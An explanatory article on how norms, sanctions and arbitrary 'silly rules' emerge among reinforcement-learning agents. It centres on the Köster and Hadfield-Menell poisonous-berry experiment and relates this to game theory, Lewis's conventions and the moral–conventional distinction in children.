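# Norms, sanctions and arbitrary rules among learning agents, and the moral–conventional distinction

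## Norms, sanctions and agents that learn from reward

Human groups classify acts as approved or disapproved and enforce the classification with sanctions. A sanction is a cost, such as a raised eyebrow or a fine, that one member imposes on another for a disapproved act. A norm is a classification that sanctions keep in force. Some computer scientists study norms by building small artificial societies in which software agents learn by trial and error and can punish one another. Developmental psychologists study them by asking children which rules a teacher could cancel. Together, the two kinds of research raise the question of whether agents that learn rules only through punishment would ever treat a rule against hurting others differently from a dress code. The answer depends largely on what such agents can learn from.

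### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment and learns to collect more reward, a number that the designer attaches to events. The agent receives an observation, such as the coloured squares around it on a grid. Its policy, the learned mapping from observations to actions, selects an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, which may be zero or negative. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm does this by making small changes to the network's weights.

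What counts is reward over the long run. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time *t* as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after seventeen steps is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The discount factor can also be read as a chance of survival, because the agent behaves as if the game had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

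When a reward or loss comes late, it is hard to work out which earlier act caused it. This is the problem of credit assignment. A chess player who loses on move forty, for example, does not learn from the loss alone which move was the mistake. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". People face the same problem with customs. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks generally give no reason for adding the ash beyond tradition.

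Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, use that custom as an example of how a rule can carry causal knowledge that no individual has. When a harmful act is penalized promptly, a learner gets an early signal instead of a delayed and ambiguous one. They applied this idea in an experiment and also found that a silly rule, an enforced ban on something harmless, could help agents learn to enforce and obey the useful rule against the harmful act.

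### Several learners at once

When several agents share an environment, each becomes part of what the others have to learn about. The usual formal description is the Markov game, which, as *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts, Michael Littman brought to the field in 1994. A Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each player. A transition function takes the current state and everybody's actions together and gives the probabilities of the next state. Each player *i* has a reward function $r^i$. If the game is partially observable, a player sees only part of the state, and its policy $\pi^i$ turns that partial view into probabilities over actions. Each player learns separately, from its own experience, to raise its own expected discounted reward:

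$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0 + \gamma r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \dots\right], \quad \text{where } r^i_t = r^i(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, and $a^1_t$ to $a^N_t$ are the players' actions at that step.

The actions of all N players appear inside each player's reward, so the worth of one agent's act depends on what the rest do.

Suppose, for example, that three agents, A, B and C, share an orchard. On each turn, an agent can pick an apple, for a reward of 1. It can also steal two apples from another agent's store, in which case the thief gains 2 and the victim loses 2. Or it can fine an agent that stole on the previous turn. The fined agent loses 3, and the agent that imposes the fine loses 1 and forgoes the apple it could have picked. If A steals from B, A gains 2 at once and, with probability *p*, is fined one turn later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9,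 that later loss of 3 counts as 2.7, so the expected return from theft is 2 − 2.7*p*. Picking earns 1, so theft is more rewarding as long as *p* is below about 0.37.

Early in training, nobody has learned to use fines, so *p* is close to zero and A learns to steal. If B and C later learn to fine every theft, the same act yields −0.7, although only the other agents' policies have changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) lists it, together with credit assignment, among the reasons why agents that learn independently find cooperation hard. Credit assignment is harder with other agents present because A must work out whose act caused a loss, and that act may have happened outside its view. Agents also have no reason to comply until some of the others punish reliably.

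### Classification and enforcement

The orchard's fines punish theft, but they could equally punish wearing hats. A classification scheme, the function that labels each act as punishable or not, determines which acts are fined. The idea comes from a theory of law. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, define a normative social order as an equilibrium in which conduct in a community follows the community's shared evaluations of behaviour. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant would gain by changing course alone. People must expect any representative member of the community to share these evaluations, so one person's private distaste does not qualify. Hadfield and Weingast call the labelling scheme a classifier, a term borrowed from machine learning, where a spam filter is a familiar example.

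The theory rests on a model that Hadfield and Weingast (2012) built in *What is Law?* to show that such an order can hold without police. A seller trades repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes can cut costs at a buyer's expense. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade in the next period. If one buyer refuses for one period, the loss is too small to deter the seller, but if both refuse, cheating becomes unprofitable. However, each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, which nobody else can observe. The buyers therefore both need to consult a public source that labels conduct as cheating or not, and each must know that the other consults it. In medieval Iceland, a "lawspeaker" filled this role by declaring the rules and leaving enforcement to private individuals.

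Shared labels are not enough to sustain a boycott, because a buyer who joins one bears a loss. She will punish a wrong done to the other buyer only if the public labels match her own view often enough that she prefers living under them to having no deterrence at all. The scheme therefore has to benefit everyone whose help is needed to enforce it. If a rule protected only one buyer, the other would not help enforce it, and the rule would no longer deter wrongs.

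Köster and colleagues applied this framework to learning agents. In their setting, a norm consists of a binary classification scheme, which the environment supplies, and an enforcement scheme, which the agents must learn to carry out. An agent complies if it avoids the acts classified as punishable, whether or not it understands what a rule is.

### Who pays for punishment

Third-party punishment is sanctioning by an agent that was not the victim, as when C fines A for robbing B. In human groups it ranges from mild criticism to expulsion and violence. Köster and colleagues consider it one of the things that distinguish human social order from that of other primates, whose cooperation rests on reciprocity. C appears to lose by punishing, since the theft took nothing from C and fining A leaves C two apples worse off than picking would have. Outside the orchard example, a punisher also risks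 retaliation.

Economists study the resulting problem with the public goods game. Members of a group decide how much to put into a common pool, and the group divides the pool equally, so a member who puts in nothing still gets a share. Punishing these free riders can make contributing the better choice. However, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains, punishment is also a contribution to the common good, and members can shirk it too. Someone who contributes to the pool but never punishes does better than someone who does both, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

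Suppose that in the orchard C fines thieves while B only picks apples. B enjoys the same protection and earns more. A learner in C's position will tend to shift towards B's policy, so *p* will fall, and once it drops below 0.37 theft becomes profitable again. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* describes the evolutionary version of this collapse, in which punishers disappear first and then cooperators.

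Yet people do punish, and so do some animals. *When Punishment Pays* gives the example of superb fairy wrens, which punish subordinates that fail to help. Theorists have proposed many explanations, including reputation, the freedom to stay out of the game, and networks in which cooperators mostly meet their neighbours. Many societies also have metanorms, or informal rules about how to punish, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that these vary widely from place to place.

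In Hadfield and Weingast's model the problem does not arise, because both buyers are indispensable. If either fails to boycott, the other players conclude that collective punishment is over, and deterrence ends. In a group of a hundred, where ninety punishers would deter as well, one absentee changes very little, so each member has less incentive to punish. The designer of a simulation can solve this more bluntly by writing a reward for correct punishment into the game, as Köster and colleagues did. Their simulation can therefore show how enforcement spreads when it benefits the enforcer, but it explains much less about why enforcement would have that benefit.

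### Conventions that need no punishment

Some regularities hold without anyone enforcing them. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), and its central case is which side of the road people drive on. The payoffs, written with the row player's first, show how this case differs from the orchard. The orchard here includes only A and B, with no fines.

| Road | Left | Right |
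|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Orchard | Pick | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Steal** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The road example has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random: both drive on the left, or both drive on the right. The orchard example has only one, mutual theft, because stealing brings in 1 more than picking whatever the other agent does. Both agents would be better off if both picked, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. An expected fine of more than 1 makes picking the better choice, which gives the same threshold of *p* as before.

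The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition, which has five conditions. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) all have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; (4) each prefers that everybody conform, provided that all but one do; and (5) the same preference would have held for some other regularity, incompatible with the first. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The fourth condition makes a convention a coordination equilibrium, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium. Where people drive on the right, for example, each driver wants to keep right and wants every other driver to do the same. The fifth condition captures the arbitrariness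 of conventions. The definition doesn't mention punishment, since the risk of a head-on collision is enough to keep drivers on the same side.

Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor objected that Lewis had left out an essential feature of conventions, which is that they concern how people ought to behave. A related complaint is that he left out the reproach that breaches draw. Lewis had anticipated this, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because a person who breaks one acts against her own preferences as well as other people's, and others will reproach or distrust her for it. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in principle share a Lewisian convention and never sanction anybody. Researchers can easily create this situation with artificial agents by switching off the fines and continuing the training. The agents should then keep driving on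 the right but stop respecting other agents' apples.

Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for an agent that learns by trial and error. Tyler Burge raised a similar objection about people. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another that served as well. His point allows a definition that fits simple learners: a convention is a regularity that members of a group follow because others in the group do, where another regularity would have served as well.

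### Hitting and pajamas

The moral–conventional distinction is the claim that people judge some violations wrong regardless of the local rule, and others wrong only because of it. Young children typically say that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher permits it, while wearing pajamas to school is wrong only if the school forbids it.

"Conventional" has a looser sense here than in Lewis. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, who in the 1970s devised the questions that separate moral from conventional judgments, seldom drew on the philosophical literature that followed Lewis's book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A dress code is a poor example of a Lewisian convention. Most people have little stake in what others wear, as the philosopher Wayne Davis pointed out about fashion, so there is little to coordinate. The pajama rule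 is better described as a norm with arbitrary content, enforced by teachers.

Before Turiel, the leading view of young children made them look much like reward-trained agents. Lawrence Kohlberg held that children from about two and a half to six understand wrong behaviour as, roughly, behaviour that adults punish. Turiel and his collaborators found that most children already respond differently to moral and conventional violations by their fourth birthday.

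Kohlberg's description would seem to fit an agent in the orchard by construction. Suppose the orchard also has a rule against hats, with the same fine of 3. When A steals, B's loss enters B's reward and never A's, so from breaking either rule A learns only the gain from the act and the risk of the fine. But A is sometimes robbed, and then it loses two apples, whereas it loses nothing when it sees somebody else's hat. A's experience thus does contain a difference between the two rules, but that difference comes from the times when A was robbed, and the fines come from the times when A broke a rule. Ordinary reward learning gives A no evident reason to connect them.

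## The poisonous-berry experiment and the effect of a pointless taboo

In the orchard, imposing a fine was a single move, like picking an apple. An agent that starts from nothing must learn to recognize an offender, get close to it and aim before it can punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, built a small world in which agents had to learn all of this. They compared groups with no rules, groups with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and groups with that taboo plus another on a harmless berry. For part of the training, the groups with the pointless extra taboo earned the most.

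The preprint of January 2020 first reported the experiment, a draft of April 2021 added tests of single agents, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in January 2022. All three give the same test statistics for the main result, so they count as one experiment rather than as an original and two replications.

### The berry world

The world is a grid 33 squares wide and 12 high. Berries of 24 colours grow on it, and they grow back so readily that the agents hardly compete for food. An agent eats a berry by stepping onto its square, which earns it 4 points. Pink berries also earn 4 points, but they are poisonous. The poison sets in 100 steps later, and every berry the agent eats from then on is worth only 1 point. Pink berries differ visibly from the others only in colour, and agents cannot see whether they or others are poisoned.

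Each population consists of 12 agents with separate neural networks, which start from random weights. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and involves eight of the twelve agents. An agent sees a window of 15 by 15 coloured pixels centred on itself. It can move, turn or fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent, and at first it acts at random. The beam can stand for anything that leaves its target worse off, including criticism or mockery. Köster and colleagues count the first 200 million steps as one fifth of training, so a full run gives each agent about a billion steps, or a million episodes.

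When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour. It stays "marked" in this way until another agent hits it with the beam. The offender cannot see its own mark, so it can discover that it broke a rule only from what the others do to it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that an agent that could see its own mark would know at once which berry had caused it, which would remove the credit assignment problem.

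When one agent fires the beam at another, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

| Event | Acting agent | Agent hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

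The three conditions differ only in which berries trigger the mark. In the no-rules condition, no berry triggers it, so firing the beam always loses points. In the important-rule condition, only the pink berry triggers it. In the silly-rule condition, the pink berry and a harmless teal berry both trigger it. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules and tested 5 without rules. Each population experienced only one condition.

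### What obeying and punishing are worth

An agent that eats a taboo berry gains 4 points but loses 35 if another agent punishes it. If *p* is the probability of punishment, the expected gain is 4 − 35*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 4/35, or about 11 percent. The real threshold is lower, because berries are plentiful and an agent that skips one loses only the time it takes to reach the next. For an agent that is already poisoned, a berry is worth 1 point and the threshold drops to 1/35, or about 3 percent. Agents can therefore do better by obeying the taboo even when most violations go unpunished.

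Slow enforcement is less effective. The agents use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a fine imposed 50 steps after the meal counts as about 21 points instead of 35. Eating the berry is then worthwhile if *p* is below about 19 percent.

The poison itself gives a much weaker signal. Discounting shrinks a loss 100 steps away to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent of its size, so the first 3 points that an agent loses to the poison count as 1.1 at the moment of eating. The later losses do add up. Suppose that an agent eats a berry every ten steps. The discounted total is then

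$$3 \times \left(0.99^{100} + 0.99^{110} + 0.99^{120} + \dots\right) \approx 11.5$$

which is nearly three times what the pink berry paid. An agent that knew about the poison would leave pink berries alone without any rule.

The agent has difficulty learning that pink berries are poisonous because, at this pace, it eats about ten other berries between the pink one and the first loss. Once it is poisoned, another pink berry does it no further damage, so it gets no new evidence against pink berries for the rest of the episode. The training method made learning harder still. The networks learned from stretches of 100 steps at a time, and a pink berry and its first effect never fell within the same stretch, so the agent could connect the two only through its own estimate of future reward.

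A punisher gains 15 points for shooting a marked target and loses 20 for shooting an unmarked one. If the shooter is right with probability *q*, the expected gain is 15*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* exceeds 20/35, or about 57 percent. An agent that fires without regard to colour will therefore lose points unless more than about 57 percent of its targets are marked. Pursuit also takes time, and 15 points are worth slightly less than four berries, so a chase is worthwhile only if the agent could not have eaten four berries in the meantime.

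The group loses 20 points with every successful punishment. An agent that eats a pink berry at step 100, and would otherwise collect 4 points every ten steps, loses 3 points on each of about 80 later berries, or 240 points in the episode. Preventing one such poisoning therefore offsets the loss from twelve punishments. Punishing an agent for eating a teal berry prevents no poisoning, so the direct effects of the silly rule can only reduce the group's points.

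### Enforcement first, then compliance

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned never fell during training. Under either set of rules, that share soon dropped below the no-rules level. After the initial learning, groups with rules also earned more total reward than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

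The agents learned the necessary skills in a fixed order. First they stopped hitting unmarked agents, which reduces the reward of both agents. Populations without rules stopped fastest, since the beam never earned them any reward. Next, in populations with rules, hits on marked agents rose steeply and then fell. Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as growing skill at enforcement.

Meanwhile the agents spent less and less of their time marked. They had begun to obey the taboo: they ate fewer taboo berries, and successful punishments declined too because there were fewer offences to punish. The drop in marked time would not be enough to show this, because a mark disappears when its bearer is punished, so quicker punishment would have the same effect. It makes sense that obedience came after punishment, given the threshold of 11 percent, which a group reaches only once enough of its members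 can hit an offender.

Populations under two taboos at first ate more taboo berries than populations under one, as expected with twice as many kinds forbidden, and they also punished more. Both numbers later fell faster than under the single taboo and reached lower levels, so late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total.

### A temporary advantage

Agents under the silly rule also spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues point out in the preprint that this does not necessarily increase the group's total reward, because agents could avoid poison by standing still, and the extra punishing reduces reward. The collective return accounts for both effects by adding up all rewards in the group and subtracting the losses from punishment.

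Köster and colleagues compared the two sets of rules by dividing training into ten periods and averaging each population's collective return in each one. They then applied a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within each group. Each population counted as one data point because its 12 agents influence one another's behaviour and so are not independent. The silly-rule populations earned significantly more in three of the ten periods.

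| Period of training | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p | Below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 | No |

The last column reflects a Bonferroni correction. Ten tests offer ten chances of a fluke, so the correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten. The fourth and fifth periods pass this stricter test and the sixth does not. The secure part of the advantage thus covers about a fifth of training, roughly from step 300 million to step 500 million. (The preprint gives the same t-values but calls the first two periods the third and fourth, perhaps because it counts from zero.)

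In the preprint, Köster and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advantage fades even though the agents continue to avoid poison better. Upholding a rule that protects nobody keeps reducing the agents' rewards, and agents may also avoid berries clumsily, for instance by moving more slowly. The 2021 draft adds that these losses may strongly offset the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

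The extra taboo therefore mainly speeds up learning. That could still matter a great deal in a human society, where children and newcomers keep arriving and the group never finishes learning. In the simulation, however, the same 12 agents learned together throughout.

Part of the advantage came from steadier punishment. In the preprint, which follows individual populations over time, some populations with only the important rule learned to hit only marked agents but later went back to hitting unmarked ones as well. Each such hit lost the group 55 points. No population under the silly rule did this. Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and they leave its cause here open. If the second taboo helps by stabilizing an unstable training method, that part of the benefit may have no counterpart among people.

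In the preprint, the experimenters also varied the number of agents in an episode from 6 to 10, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28, and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps. They predicted that the silly rule would help more in crowded worlds, where offenders are easier to see and reach, and in worlds where the poison is harder to trace. The size of the rule's advantage depended on all three settings (p = 0.02, 0.04 and 0.004) and tended to move in the predicted direction.

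The silly rule's advantage did not rise steadily, though. Across group sizes, it peaked at eight agents, the standard number. The comparison used only the periods of training in which the standard world had already shown an advantage, which may have favoured the standard world. The tests also show only that the setting makes a difference, not that a harder problem makes the silly rule more useful, so the support for the prediction is weaker than the p-values might suggest.

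### Why practice at punishing carries over

Köster and colleagues argue that the silly rule helps because agents enforce both rules in the same way, whereas obeying each rule means avoiding a different berry. An agent that has eaten a teal berry turns the same colour as one that has eaten a pink berry. To punish either, another agent has to notice the colour, come within range, turn and fire. Offences against the silly rule therefore give agents more chances to practise a skill they also need to enforce the important rule.

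Obedience does not carry over in the same way. An agent must recognize a forbidden berry before eating it, and learning to avoid teal berries does not help it recognize pink ones. The silly rule helps agents avoid pink berries only indirectly, by making other agents better at punishing. An agent that eats a pink berry is then fined sooner and more reliably, which makes it easier to connect the loss with the berry.

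According to the 2021 draft, a group cannot always get its practice from a second useful rule, because useful rules require some insight into what causes harm, but it can invent silly rules whenever it needs them.

In a model like the orchard, each agent simply chooses whether to fine, so practice plays no role. Köster and colleagues see this as a reason to study norms with agents that must learn how to carry out their choices. But their own design makes enforcement unusually easy to transfer between taboos, because every offender gets the same mark. If each taboo had its own colour, agents would have to learn separately that each colour signals a reward, and only the chasing and aiming would carry over. Among people, telling whether somebody has broken a rule can be a large part of enforcing it, and learning to spot tax fraud is of little help in spotting bad table manners.

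To find out what individual agents had learned, the experimenters saved copies of each agent at 20 points in training and tested each copy alone, with learning switched off. They placed the copy in a small, otherwise empty room, facing one object: the pink berry, the harmless berry that the silly rule made taboo, one of four ordinary berries, or a marked agent. They counted the steps until the copy ate the berry or fired at the agent, up to a limit of 30, and ran each trial 20 times. Fewer steps indicate a stronger tendency to eat or to punish.

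The results matched the behaviour in the full episodes. Agents from both rule conditions learned to avoid the pink berry, but agents from the no-rules condition did not. Agents trained under the silly rule also avoided the teal berry. They avoided the pink berry more than agents from the important-rule condition did and were quicker to fire at a marked agent. The objects did not include an unmarked agent, so this test measures readiness to punish, and the evidence on accuracy comes only from the full episodes.

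If practice is the explanation, populations that punish more at the start should suffer less poisoning later. Köster and colleagues checked this within each condition by comparing the first 200 million steps with the next 200 million, using data from the full episodes and, separately, from the single-object tests. A correlation of −1 would mean that one quantity falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 would mean no such relation.

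| Correlation across 15 populations | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early punishment and later time poisoned (full episodes) | −0.79 (p = 0.0004) | −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
| Early readiness to punish and later approach to the pink berry (single-object tests) | −0.86 (p < 0.0001) | −0.46 (p = 0.085) |

Under the important rule, the relation is strong on both measures. Under the silly rule it points the same way, but neither figure is statistically significant. The 2021 draft gave the first silly-rule figure as −0.5 (p = 0.057), so this evidence became weaker between the draft and publication. The draft suggests that the conditions differ because nearly all populations under the silly rule punished heavily early on, leaving little variation from which to measure a correlation. This is plausible. With only 15 populations, a correlation of −0.39 is also compatible with a true value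 anywhere between about −0.75 and +0.15, so the silly-rule figures provide little evidence for or against the practice explanation.

Even the strong correlations may arise because some populations learn everything faster than others, and so both punish early and avoid poison early. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the first correlation could be confounded, because agents in a full episode react to one another, and they offer the single-object tests as a remedy. Those tests remove the influence of other agents during testing, but don't control for differences in learning speed between populations.

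The experimenters decided which populations had the second taboo, so there is little doubt that the taboo itself produced the faster learning. Good evidence suggests that it did so by giving punishers more practice, but this is still an inference. A further condition could have tested it more directly, for example by making agents that had broken no rule occasionally change colour at random, which would give punishers extra practice without a second taboo.

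### Two taboos that look alike

Breaking the important rule has the same immediate consequences as breaking the silly one. The offender is marked, and if another agent punishes it, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15. Köster and colleagues remark that the two rules are "isomorphic" (identical in structure) from the agents' perspective, unless the agents have learned how the poison works. The no-rules populations suggest that agents are unlikely to learn this from experience alone. An agent in the silly-rule condition may therefore obey one rule that protects it and another that does nothing for it, without treating the two differently.

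The terms "important rule" and "silly rule" come from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which defines an important rule as one that directly benefits others when an agent follows it, as with speed limits. The paper argues that silly rules show agents whether their group enforces its rules. The taboo on pink berries, the experiment's important rule, does not fit that definition, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. It is a prudential rule, closer to "don't drink from that well" than to "don't hit", which limits what the experiment can show about moral rules.

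Researchers have since used arbitrary rules for a different purpose, to make sure that an agent learned a norm from its group and did not already know it. *NormGym* (2026) has a newcomer infer one of 50 arbitrary norms from others' behavior and from public sanctions. *Reading the Room* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with invented rules such as replacing "because" with "brimble".

### What the experimenters supplied

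Köster and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, so the agents could not propose a taboo, drop one or disagree about what it covered, and the mark never appeared on an innocent agent. In the preprint, they say the next step is to study how norms emerge and change over time. In the published version, they add that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society and that they only assume their results would hold in larger populations.

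Köster and colleagues call the reward they gave for hitting a marked agent "hefty" and say they have not shown that punishment will evolve. They mention several ways such a reward might have arisen among humans. People may have helped victims retaliate and received something from them in return. Cooperative punishers may have signalled their presence and acted only when enough others were willing to join. Or a slight tendency to punish what others punish may have been enough, if groups also punished those who failed to punish. The simulation does not include punishment for failing to punish, but they conjecture that agents would learn it if those who ignored an offence were also marked.

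The higher group returns also do not show that human societies have silly rules because of this benefit, and Köster and colleagues warn against that inference. An evolutionary explanation would have to show that second-order free riding on the silly rule does not outweigh the advantage to the group. Köster and colleagues respond that their agents have no separate inclination to enforce silly rules. The agents learn to punish whatever the group marks, and evolution would act on that general inclination.

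This response works only if individuals cannot easily tell the two kinds of rule apart, or gain nothing by doing so. In the simulation they gain nothing, because punishing either offence earns 15 points. But a person who suspects that a food taboo is pointless may have good reason to ignore breaches of it and put the effort into punishing thieves instead.

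## Rival explanations of why arbitrary rules might help a group

A rule against something harmless might help a group by giving its members practice at punishing. Other researchers have proposed that such rules let members see how well their group enforces its norms, that they help people find suitable partners, or that they survive because nobody can tell which inherited customs matter.

The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, have customs that could fit any of these explanations. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, cites an ethnography in which Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. Smoking may harden the shaft, but it seems to do nothing for the feathers. One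 man instead makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village.

### Rules that show whether enforcement works

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield model a person deciding whether to stay in a group. She benefits from staying if enough of the others enforce the rules that protect her, but she does not know how many of them do. Silly rules give her more chances to find out. They call this benefit "legibility", a term borrowed from robotics, where it describes behaviour that makes an intention easy to read.

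Each interaction in the model involves two randomly paired group members, a potential victim and a bystander, and an outsider called the "scofflaw". Some members are punishers, who always punish violations, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small amount *c* in every interaction to signal that they are ready to punish, and the scofflaw obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 when he does not. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

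If θ is the share of punishers in the group, a potential victim under an important rule can expect θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, points. Before each round, a member can leave for a payoff of 0, so ignoring the signalling cost, staying is worthwhile if θ is above one half. A member who leaves never has reason to return, because she learns nothing new about the group while she is away.

A member's belief about θ consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers she has already met. (They are the parameters of a beta distribution.) Her estimate of the chance that the next bystander is a punisher is

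$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each punisher she meets adds 1 to α, and each non-punisher adds 1 to β. A confident member with α = 30 and β = 20 and an unsure member with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 both estimate the chance at 0.6. After meeting one non-punisher, the confident member's estimate drops to 0.59 and the unsure member's drops to 0.4. The confident member would have to meet eleven non-punishers in a row before her estimate fell below one half.

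The density *d* is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. These interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. At a density of 0.9, a member goes through ten interactions for every important one, and in the other nine she learns about her neighbours at no risk. To keep the total value of the important interactions the same, the model adjusts the discount factor:

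$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1 - d)(1 - \gamma)$$

With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, for example, the adjusted factor is 0.99.

If signalling is free, a higher density is always better for members. The proof considers a member who stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) rounds and then makes a final decision. At a density of 0.9999, she watches 100 rounds, and the expected number involving an important rule is only 0.01. As the density approaches 1, she learns the true share of punishers with almost no risk of being harmed while she watches.

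The result depends on *c*, the number of points a punisher loses with each signal. If 60 percent of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth an average of 0.1 points to each member, because she is the potential victim half the time and then expects 0.2. At a density of 0.9, a punisher signals ten times per important interaction. She loses 0.2 points if *c* = 0.02, so she does better to leave, but only 0.005 if *c* = 0.0005. Non-punishers lose no points this way, so when *c* is high, silly rules drive out the punishers, whom the group needs most.

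Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield simulated groups of 100 agents in three situations, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting α and β | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | More departures and collapses |
| Members lose confidence without cause | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
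| Enforcement has really weakened | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups collapse faster, if signalling is cheap |

In a stable group, members already know how many punishers there are, so silly rules only lower their payoffs. At *c* = 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. After an unfounded loss of confidence, about 75 percent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed, with about 50 members on average, after 250 timesteps (one timestep is the time in which an agent can expect one important interaction). Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized, if they survived at all.

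When enforcement had actually weakened, most of the groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed within a few timesteps. The researchers count this as an advantage, because with 40 percent punishers a potential victim expects to lose 0.2 points and is better off outside the group. In this model, then, silly rules help members discover sooner whether a group is worth staying in, but do not in themselves hold it together.

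The model assumes that a punisher enforces every rule. This is a strong assumption, because members know which rules are silly and could save effort by not enforcing them. If people punished thieves but ignored breaches of the dress code, their treatment of a badly dressed neighbour would reveal little about how safe property was.

Researchers do not appear to have replicated the model since its publication in 2018 or tested it on human groups. *Reading the Room* (2026) cites it to support the claim that silly rules are essential to a normative system's stability. The simulations support a weaker claim, since silly rules helped only when they imposed little burden and members were unsure about enforcement. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield left open whether many artificial agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars on a highway, would make it harder for people to judge how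 well their group enforces its rules.

### Rules that mark the group

People usually cannot tell in advance what a stranger considers proper behaviour, but they can see how she dresses. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, used a mathematical model to show how dress or dialect could come to indicate a person's norms. In the model, each person follows one of two norms, and two people who meet both earn more if they follow the same one. Each person also has a visible marker, such as a hat, and tends to choose partners with the same marker. People copy those who do well, and some people move between groups.

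At first, the marker may not help people predict each other's norms. Suppose that in one village 90 percent of people follow norm A and 90 percent wear hats, while in another both figures are 10 percent, and that hats and norms are unrelated within each village. If the two populations mix completely, 82 percent of people will either wear a hat and follow norm A or do neither. People who choose a partner with the same headgear will now usually get one with the same norm. Those with the common combinations earn more, others copy them, and the link between hats and norms grows stronger. In the simulations, this happened only if people relied on the marker often enough and did not copy their norm and marker from different people too often.

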